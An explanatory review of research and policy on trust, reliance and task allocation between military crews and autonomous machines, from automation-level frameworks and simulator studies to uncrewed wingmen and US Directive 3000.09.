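# Trust and the Division of Tasks Between Military Crews and Autonomous Machines

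## What trust and reliance mean for a crew working with a machine

Human-machine teaming means work that people and partly autonomous machines do together. In armed forces, the machines fly aircraft, search, identify targets, and recommend actions or carry them out, while the crew sets the goals and is responsible for the result. Anyone setting up such a crew has to decide which tasks to give the machine, what its displays should show, how to train people to work with it, and how to test the crew and machine together before lives depend on them. The teaming succeeds if people rely on the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

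The evidence comes mainly from four settings. Cockpit automation takes over part of the flying from a pilot who is still aboard, for instance by pulling the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Uncrewed wingmen are pilotless aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter and take tasks from its pilot. Ground robots carry supplies, scout or handle explosives for soldiers on foot. Air defence crews sit at consoles where a computer classifies radar tracks and, in some modes, launches the missiles itself, as the American Patriot system can.

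### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They could use the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail as clues. They had 10 seconds, or 7 in some rounds, and usually saw only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or from a human analyst, and could keep their first answer or switch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

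When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18% of the time. These figures account for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. However, the 44.4% probably overstates how often cadets refused advice. It is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, since 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and about 44% of rounds included AI advice, or roughly 519. So the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct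 first answer, and cadets who kept that answer were counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the Aegis combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

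### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Most researchers follow *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) in defining trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Vulnerability is an important part of this definition. A cadet who earns 0.1% of a course's points for finishing a survey, regardless of their answers, is hardly vulnerable to a bad recommendation, unlike an air defence officer.

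Trustworthiness is what the machine can do in a given situation. Reliance is the person leaving a task to the machine or acting on its output. Lee and See treat trust as part of a chain, borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An operator who thinks well of a classifier may still overrule it when very sure of their own eyes, and one who thinks poorly of it may accept its answer because seven seconds is too short to do anything else.

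In the West Point figures, a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether they would follow its wrong advice. Cadets and the public reported similar trust, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The trust questions concerned AI in general, so trust in the particular machine might have predicted more.

US Army researchers Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 active-duty aviators perform several simulated flying tasks at once. Automation was available for four of the tasks and was correct either 70% or 90% of the time. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their stated trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. The kind of task and how busy they were did make a difference. Seventeen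 people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring reliance from a questionnaire.

When the machine is an alarm, reliance takes two forms. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from carrying on undisturbed while it is silent. (Meyer calls the latter "reliance", a narrower use of the word than the one here.) In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed dangers should make the crew less confident that silence means safety.

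Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance with an alarm and reliance on its silence are separate. They gave 32 students a joystick tracking task and a gauge to check for failures, which took some mental arithmetic. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. A third had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures, and a fourth had one that caught all 40 but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Misses made students less willing to trust silence but did not change how they responded to alarms. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked worse than those with the perfect one even while the alarm was silent, because they were checking the gauge anyway, and they were also the worst at detecting failures. The groups had only eight students each,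 but earlier simulations with pilots flying uncrewed aircraft had given similar results.

### When trust fits the machine

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand, overtrust when it exceeds that ability, and distrust when it falls short. Lee and See add two other properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. A crew with poor resolution trusts a classifier that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments. An officer might rightly trust a system to track aircraft but not to identify their type, or trust it to do both until jamming starts.

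The cadets showed something like resolution. They switched answers in 8.5% of cases when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the label did not indicate whether a given answer was right. They read the cadets' behaviour as good calibration, but it shows only that the cadets adjusted sensibly to a description. Whether they would adjust to a real change in accuracy remains untested.

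Keeping these terms separate is useful because each can change without the others. A faulty software update lowers a machine's trustworthiness, but if nobody tells the crew, their trust and reliance stay the same, so their trust is no longer calibrated. An order to keep the system in automatic mode raises the crew's reliance on it without changing how much they trust it.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

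Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for poor reliance on automation, including misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when it should not be relied on. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more until it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers.

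Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms and to designers who overlook how rare their target is. Suppose one radar contact in a thousand is hostile, and a detector flags 99% of the hostile contacts and 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 contacts, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 9% of its alerts are real. A crew that learns to ignore these alerts is right that most are false, but it will also ignore the 99 real ones.

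They call it abuse when designers or managers automate a function without regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the automation doesn't. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to look beyond the operator to designers and managers when assigning blame for an accident.

Complacency is the habit of checking too little on a machine that usually works. The evidence that it is a character flaw is poor. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected more of a steadily reliable machine's failures (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%). Automation bias is the narrower tendency to favour the machine's output over contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine did not flag (an error of omission). A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found more such errors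 with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

A crew's workload and situation awareness both affect trust and reliance. Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to a person's capacity. In Ranes and colleagues' simulator, aviators under higher workload more often did what the automation prompted, regardless of how much they said they trusted it. Using the automation improved their scores, but they did not feel less loaded. The psychologist Mica Endsley describes situation awareness as having three levels, which are perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A person who has lost situation awareness cannot check the machine against their own understanding of the situation.

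### Who acts and who watches

The errors a crew can make depend on how it shares control with the machine. Under manual control, a person does the task, perhaps with instruments. Under in-the-loop control, the machine proposes an action and a person must approve it before anything happens, as in the West Point task. Under supervisory control, the machine does the work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Under autonomy, the machine completes the task with no one able to intervene in time. Engineers divide this range into finer levels of automation, and a single aircraft may use several levels at once for different functions.

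A person in the loop always has a proposal to accept or refuse, and so mostly risks errors of commission. Supervisors, such as the Royal Majesty's crew, mostly risk errors of omission, because the machine carries on unless somebody notices a problem. The West Point experiment could not detect omissions, since cadets could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Its encouraging result is therefore weak evidence of how cadets would do on a long, quiet watch.

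### Where trust comes from

In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments and sorted the reasons people's trust differs into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, shaped by personality, culture or age. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task's difficulty, the risk, and the person's workload and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from experience, first from training and the machine's reputation, then from how it performs in use.

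For an armed force, the layers of trust differ mainly in what it can do about them. It can select people by their disposition to trust but can hardly change that disposition. It can change the situation by giving a crew fewer tasks or more time, and it can shape learned trust through training and display design. Lee and See report that, between people, disposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship goes on, so learned trust should matter more over time. Disposition still mattered after short simulator trials by Ranes and colleagues, in which aviators who were readier to trust technology in general also reported more trust in the automation they had just used.

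Lee and See divide what people learn about a machine into three categories. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the crew is using it for that reason. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, a crew that knows only that a machine has performed well cannot tell in which new situations it will fail.

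### Teammate or tool

People have long disagreed about whether to call such a machine a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership between person and computer, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend the abilities of people who stayed in control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now argues Engelbart's side and would replace "teammate" with "supertool".

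The case for calling a machine a "teammate" starts from what the crew needs to know. US Army researchers worked with a simulated robotic mule that carries a squad's supplies and decides for itself whether to move on, reroute or seek cover. A crew needs more than operating instructions to work with such a machine. Chen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that information has to flow both ways. For example, a planning program may build a route around three constraints, one of which the soldiers know from an intelligence report to be irrelevant. Unless the program displays its constraints and accepts a correction, the plan will be worse than necessary. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) extends the argument to AI agents in general, arguing that once software learns and makes its own decisions, people need new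 rules for delegating to it and dividing responsibility.

Those who prefer "tool" care most about control and accountability. A human teammate shares the danger and can answer for a mistake, and a machine does neither. Calling a machine a teammate may also lead a crew to assume it has goodwill, and so to trust it for reasons unrelated to its performance. Chen and colleagues themselves note that the person usually keeps final authority in combat, and a relationship in which one side always commands is a weak form of partnership.

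Experiments do not settle the matter, partly because researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 papers on human-AI teams and found that the label covered five kinds of team. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system admitted staff to a building; in another, two people and an AI photographed targets on an aerial reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli point out that the usual definitions give no way to tell when a tool has become a teammate. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) concludes from their review that nearly half of this literature concerns an assistant that acts only when its user starts the exchange, which Engelbart would have recognised as a tool. Anyone applying a finding about "teammates" to a wingman or a missile battery therefore needs to check first what kind of team the study examined.

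The two views give designers different priorities. Someone building a tool will focus on predictable controls, a quick override and a record of who decided what. Someone building a teammate will want displays of the machine's plans and reasons, a way for the crew to tell it their intentions, and practice together. A machine can have all of these, and one that chooses its own actions in combat probably needs them. The two views conflict over humanlike features such as a name, a voice or a personality. People respond socially to computers, and Lee and See cite experiments in which users more readily accepted software whose displayed personality resembled their own. Such features can make a crew trust a machine more without making it more capable.

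## Dividing tasks between the crew and the machine

Whether designers think of a machine as a tool or a teammate, someone has to decide what it does and what the crew does. This decision, called role allocation, also covers who may start an action, who must approve it and who can stop it. Designers usually list the functions a mission needs, set a level of automation for each, assign authority and responsibility, and then check that anyone who is supposed to intervene can do so.

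The list has to be fairly detailed to be useful. For example, "attack the target" covers at least five functions: searching, tracking, identifying, deciding whether to shoot, and releasing the weapon. A pilot might gladly hand over searching and tracking to the machine but keep the decision to shoot.

### Fitts's list and the ten levels

In a 1951 study of American air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from cases and exercising judgment. They considered machines better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. The list suggests a simple rule that each function should go to whichever side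 does it better. Some entries are out of date, since software now beats people at many kinds of pattern recognition. The rule also gives each function entirely to a person or a machine, but in most real systems they share the work.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing in 1978 about remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten ways of sharing it:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
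3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program judges that necessary.
10. It decides and acts without involving the person at all.

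Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is too distracted or overloaded to respond, a level 5 weapon doesn't fire, but a level 6 weapon does. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

A single level of automation cannot describe a whole aircraft, however. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level. Information acquisition is gathering data, for example by pointing a radar. Information analysis is working out what the data mean, decision selection is choosing what to do, and action implementation is doing it. A missile-warning system might gather and analyse data almost alone but leave the choice of response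 to the pilot. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, uses "type" for the stage that the automation supports and "level" for the division of control within it. Taylor blames many of automation's unexpected harms on designers who fix both in advance, which is the argument for changing the allocation in flight.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a way to choose the levels. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill. Then the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and revises the level if necessary. Cummings and colleagues list the risks of too much and too little automation. With too much, operators lose skill and awareness, and they need time to diagnose a failure before they can take over. With too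 little, routine work overloads them, their results vary more, and they rely on biased rules of thumb.

### Whether tasks can be handed over at all

Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this approach in 2002. They argued that it assumes a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, automation changes the work. A pilot who hands target identification to an autonomous wingman no longer has to study the image, but takes on tasks that weren't on the original list, such as judging whether the wingman is right, remembering which contacts it has already labelled, and noticing when its camera has iced over. Dekker and Woods thought designers should spend less time on who does what and more on how people and machines work together.

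Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned a similar criticism into a design method called coactive design. For every task, the designer asks who could do it, who could help, and what each side would need from the other. The method sorts these needs into three kinds: observing what the other is doing, predicting what it will do next, and directing it. Even if an uncrewed wingman can fly a route unaided, for instance, the pilot still needs a way to tell it about a new missile site.

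Defenders of stages and levels accept part of this. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2003 proposal by Christopher Miller and Parasuraman to split each stage into smaller tasks with their own levels, which deals with the complaint that the stages are too coarse. The 2000 procedure already included the question of how automation changes the operator's work, so it allows for changes in that work. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens answered later criticism from the engineer David Kaber by proposing both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model. Wickens claimed these would meet some, though not all, of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

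The defenders' best argument is that their framework makes predictions that experiments can check. If more automation leaves people less involved, people should perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. But coactive design shows a designer what the pilot and wingman need to tell each other, which the framework does not. It makes sense to draft an allocation with stages and levels, then check it for dependencies.

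### What more automation gains and costs

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the prediction in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a stage, covered a later stage, or covered more stages. Because the experiments measured very different things, the team ranked the designs within each experiment by automation and by performance, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

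More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, since a taller tree falls further. Situation awareness and self-reported workload also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 and −0.24), although in two experiments workload was markedly higher with more automation.

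They also looked for a point at which the drawbacks increase sharply, and placed it between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In six experiments comparing designs on either side of that point, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They attribute this to the way choosing an action keeps a person's understanding of the situation fresh, and they advise keeping people involved in decisions wherever taking over after a failure is a serious concern.

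The −0.90 correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1.0, and both came from Onnasch's own research group. The ranking method also depends only on whether a difference was statistically significant, so a correlation of −1 can represent a modest loss. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

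Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, doubt that anyone can use data like Onnasch's to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather study real work and draw design principles from it. Onnasch's results therefore give fighter cockpit designers good reason to test what happens when the automation fails, but designers cannot use them to predict how much worse the pilot will do.

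### An autopilot that avoids enemy ships

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, a 2024 Georgia Tech simulator study by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compared two ways of assigning the task of avoiding enemy ships. Twenty-eight people who were not pilots acted as the intelligence analyst aboard a surveillance aircraft flown by an automated pilot. They had to classify ships along a coast, some of which were armed and would damage the aircraft if it came within range. In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to set new waypoints to steer it around the enemy ships. In the other, the automated pilot avoided them itself.

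The avoiding autopilot used control barrier functions. For each enemy ship, a function *h* is positive while the aircraft is outside the ship's range, zero at the edge and negative inside. The software limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero, so the aircraft must slow its approach as it nears the edge and can never cross it. At each moment the software looks for the control input that satisfies this limit for every ship and differs as little as possible from the one it would otherwise have used. When several ships close in and their ranges overlap, there may be no such input.

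The two autopilots did about equally well under a light task load. Under a heavy load, the avoiding autopilot took less damage, but its missions lasted longer. Its results also varied less from one analyst to another. On a 0-to-1 score combining damage and time, the middle half of scores spanned 0.057 with the avoiding autopilot and 0.163 with the other.

Sometimes the software could find no safe path and flew on into the ship's range without warning the analysts. Those who did not notice and reroute it took damage. Agbeyibor and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is partly fair, but the analysts had almost nothing to notice. They had handed over the routing but were still responsible for catching its failures, with no signal for when to step in.

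Situation awareness also seemed worse with the avoiding autopilot. Under heavy load, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after flying with the simpler autopilot, but only 44.4% did after flying with the avoiding one. The gap may partly be due to a harder question, since participants had to recall roughly how many red targets had appeared with the simpler autopilot, and which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships with the avoiding one. Eye tracking showed no difference in how long people looked at the control station, so if their awareness did fall, it was not because they looked at the station less.

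### One pilot and one armed wingman

As an example of the whole procedure, suppose a fighter pilot commands one armed, uncrewed wingman on a patrol where both enemy and civilian aircraft may appear. The table gives a possible first draft of the allocation, using Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

| Function | Level | What the pilot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Flying and avoiding collisions | 7 | Sets the formation and can order the wingman away |
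| Searching | 7 | Sets the area and decides whether the radar may transmit |
| Tracking contacts | 7 | Can ask which sensor a track came from |
| Identifying a contact | 4 | Accepts or rejects the proposed identity |
| Choosing a target | 3 | Picks from a short list |
| Releasing a weapon | 5 | Must approve every release |
| Dodging an incoming missile | 7 | Learns of the manoeuvre as it happens |
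| Responding to a lost data link | 7 | Sets the route home before take-off |

The wingman gets a high level of autonomy for flying because the pilot cannot fly two aircraft at once, and for dodging missiles because there is no time to ask the pilot. The Georgia Tech failures suggest that, for both tasks, the wingman must warn the pilot when it cannot find a safe path. It also needs a safe default, such as turning away from the fighter, for when the pilot is too busy to respond.

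Identification stays at level 4 because a mistake could kill the people aboard an airliner, and because the pilot may have information the wingman lacks, such as a change to a civilian flight plan. Along with the proposed identity, the pilot should see the camera image and the other aircraft's transponder reply and course. A label and a percentage alone would give the pilot no way to check the identification. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice fairly well when they had a clear picture to check it against.

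*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides some direct evidence on weapon release. People in a simulated flying task worked by hand, with full automation, or with partial automation, in which a computer found and identified the target while they controlled the weapon. They responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. The study concludes that performance alone is reason enough for pilots to keep control of the final release, apart from any moral case. But faster monitoring does not prove that a pilot will refuse to fire at the wrong aircraft. A pilot who has approved twenty correct proposals may approve an incorrect one out of habit.

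The designer then has to check the draft for dependencies. The pilot can judge only the contacts that the wingman has found and tracked, so a mistake at level 7 limits what the pilot can correct at level 4. Timing is also a problem, because the wingman is most likely to ask for permission to fire when enemies are close and the pilot's own aircraft is in danger. The designer has to decide what happens to a request that nobody answers. At level 5 the request should lapse, and the wingman should not be able to use a permission given a minute earlier against a contact that has since turned away.

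People should be responsible for the decisions they have the authority to make. The pilot is responsible for approving a weapon release, and the mission commander for the area and rules the pilot was given. If the software mislabels an airliner and the pilot cannot tell from the display, much of the responsibility belongs to those who tested and fielded the software. Assigning responsibility before the flight helps reveal any division of tasks that would hold someone responsible for an action they had no real chance to stop.

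### Whether a veto arrives in time

Now suppose the designers want faster shots and raise weapon release to level 6. The wingman announces a target and fires 15 seconds later unless the pilot objects. All the times in this example are invented:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the announcement | 4 |
| Checking the target | 8 |
| Finding the veto control and using it | 5 |
| **Total needed** | **17** |
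| **Time before the wingman fires** | **15** |

A pilot who works at this pace and checks the target properly vetoes two seconds after the missile has launched, and so cannot stop any of the shots they nominally supervise. The pilot can veto in time only by skipping part of the check and relying on a hunch.

A window of exactly 17 seconds would still be too short in many cases, because response times vary. If the total averages 17 seconds with a standard deviation of 3 (again, invented figures), about a quarter of vetoes would arrive within 15 seconds and half within 17. The pilot would need about 22 seconds to veto in time on 95% of occasions, or about 28 if another task occupied the first six seconds after the announcement.

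The designers could lengthen the window, put the veto on the control stick, or have the wingman gather the evidence before it makes the announcement. They could also go back to level 5, where a slow response from the pilot leads to a missed shot instead of a wrong one. The argument for level 6 is strongest when waiting is deadly, as when a missile will hit in 12 seconds and a person needs 17 to approve the interceptor. Air defence systems have such modes for this reason. One is Patriot's automatic mode, which gives the operator about 15 seconds to veto, according to Cummings and colleagues. The argument is weak for a wingman hunting targets that could wait half a minute.

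### What pilots have delegated so far

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed wingman made by Anduril, in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave the drone high-level tactical directives, and its software carried them out through what the US Air Force described as dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown alongside such drones during the summer but had not controlled them.

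The pilot therefore exercised supervisory control, delegating the flying and at least part of the tactics but keeping the choice of what to attempt. The Air Force's description is too general to place weapon release on the ten-level scale, because a "simulated combat task" could mean anything from following a target to simulating a shot. The pilot directed only one drone. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that earlier proposals ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

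Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. These operators only had to give high-level instructions and had no aircraft to fly, so a fighter pilot could probably supervise far fewer machines.

On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that connecting pilots to so much information risks "drowning people in the data". Trevithick reports that Cropsey believes mental load already overwhelms operators, and that lethal decisions in battle will need to be largely intuitive for the people making them. Cropsey compared the ideal to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

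An interface can simplify a decision too much. Cummings and colleagues showed military personnel two displays for matching missiles to missions. The detailed display gave them too much work, while the graphical one, where software had narrowed the choices, gave them too little detail to understand the problem fully. Similarly, a pilot with a one-touch "approve" button has little work but also little basis for refusing. It is better to reduce the pilot's workload by giving the machine whole functions that need little judgment, such as formation flying, so that the pilot has time to look at the evidence for the few remaining decisions.

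### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on these questions is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. Anyone setting up a crew should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 one. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego expressed concern that a rapid revision could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

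The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define the phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The policy has never banned autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy did not require a "human in the loop" and never used those words. Developers had to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption.

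The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself once someone has activated it. It is operator-supervised if a person can watch and override it. In the wingman example, the level 5 design is semi-autonomous because the pilot picks the target and approves the shot. If the wingman picked its own target and fired unless vetoed, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

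The same hardware can fall into either category. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who supervises and can step in. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said the operator still made the final decision on whether to engage. If an operator selects a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the definitions do not settle whether the drones may hunt them down one by one.

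The directive requires the armed services to teach operators and commanders what a system can do and where its limits lie in realistic conditions, and to keep that training under review. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

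The directive calls for rigorous hardware and software tests and for realistic trials against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. The directive sets no minimum time for a veto, so a 15-second window could meet the written requirements even if operators need 17 seconds. Only a trial with real operators under a realistic workload would reveal that problem.

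The US Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put more detail into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the committee's draft defence bill of June 2026, which would require ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data for controllers, and records of how the system selected its targets. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which would help designers replace invented numbers with real ones. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion, and the Arms Control Association judged it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress.

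## Moving tasks between crew and machine during a mission

A fixed division of tasks, such as the one drafted for the fighter pilot and the wingman, suits some parts of a flight better than others. On a quiet patrol, the pilot has time to study the image of every contact and may lose concentration if the machine does too much, but while dodging a missile, the pilot has no time for images. Designers can therefore let the division change in flight. With adaptive automation, the machine decides when to take a task or give it back, whereas with adaptable automation, the crew decides. Many systems mix the two, for instance by having the machine propose a change that takes effect only if the crew accepts it.

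The main argument for adaptive automation is that people need help most when they have the least time to ask for it. Delegating adds to a pilot's workload, because the pilot has to notice the overload, choose a task to hand over, instruct the machine and check that it has started. A pilot absorbed in one problem may not realise that another task is overdue. Adaptive automation can also return work to a crew with too little to do, which few crews would think to request.

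The argument for adaptable automation is that the crew knows things the machine doesn't, such as why they have put a task off. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman favour this approach in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007) and model it on how people delegate to each other. A crew that moves a task itself also knows who now has it. People also keep relying on automation longer when they chose to delegate than when a prompt told them to.

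### What can trigger a change

An adaptive system needs a trigger for moving tasks between crew and machine. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists mission events, the crew's performance, their physiological signals, models of the crew, and combinations of these as possible triggers.

The simplest trigger for moving a task is an event. For example, software might switch on all of an aircraft's defences whenever the pilot begins a pop-up attack. The crew can learn such a rule before take-off, so the change should not surprise them. But the rule only works for events the designers foresaw. It also ignores how the crew is coping, so it helps even when the pilot has everything under control and gives no help to a pilot who is struggling on a routine leg.

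A performance trigger starts automation when the crew's score on some task drops. It adjusts to the individual, but only after errors have begun, and many important tasks produce no score. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested one with 16 young adults, who supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. The participants identified targets, rerouted the robot, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved. They had no automation in some missions, and in others software took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements so far.

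In the second half of the mission, participants noticed 22.6% of icon changes without automation, 42.9% when it always came on and 57.8% in the adaptive missions. Their workload ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, averaged 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 respectively. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the extra gain to helping people only when they need it. However, the trigger fired in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so nearly everyone got the same help at the same moment as in the missions where it always came on. The results also held when the researchers left out the participants whose trigger had not fired. Better targeting therefore cannot explain the difference, and the experiment is only weak evidence for the trigger, though it is good evidence for the target software.

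The trigger was also noisy, because it depended on only four icon changes. Someone who notices half of all changes on average would notice at most one of the four about 31% of the time, and so get unneeded help. Someone who notices only a quarter on average would notice at least two about 26% of the time, and so get no help despite needing it.

Physiological triggers estimate workload from signals such as heart rate, brain activity and pupil size, so they can act before an error occurs. In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force trained a neural network on each operator's signals to recognise overload during a simulated drone mission. Operators did better when the network triggered help than when they had no help or got it at random times. The random condition is an important control because extra help tends to improve performance whenever it comes. The gain was larger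 when the researchers set the criteria for each operator instead of using group averages.

The weakness of physiological switching is its signals, which Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* as noisy and dependent on the person and the situation. They also note that models often fail to carry over to new operators. A pilot's heart also beats faster from heat, fear or hard manoeuvring, and pupils respond to light. The signals also change once the aid switches on. *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* treats this as an opportunity for the person and the system to adapt to each other, which takes practice. In one simulation with several drones, operators at first did slightly better when they switched on the aids by hand than when physiological signals triggered them, but results with physiological switching improved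 over later sessions.

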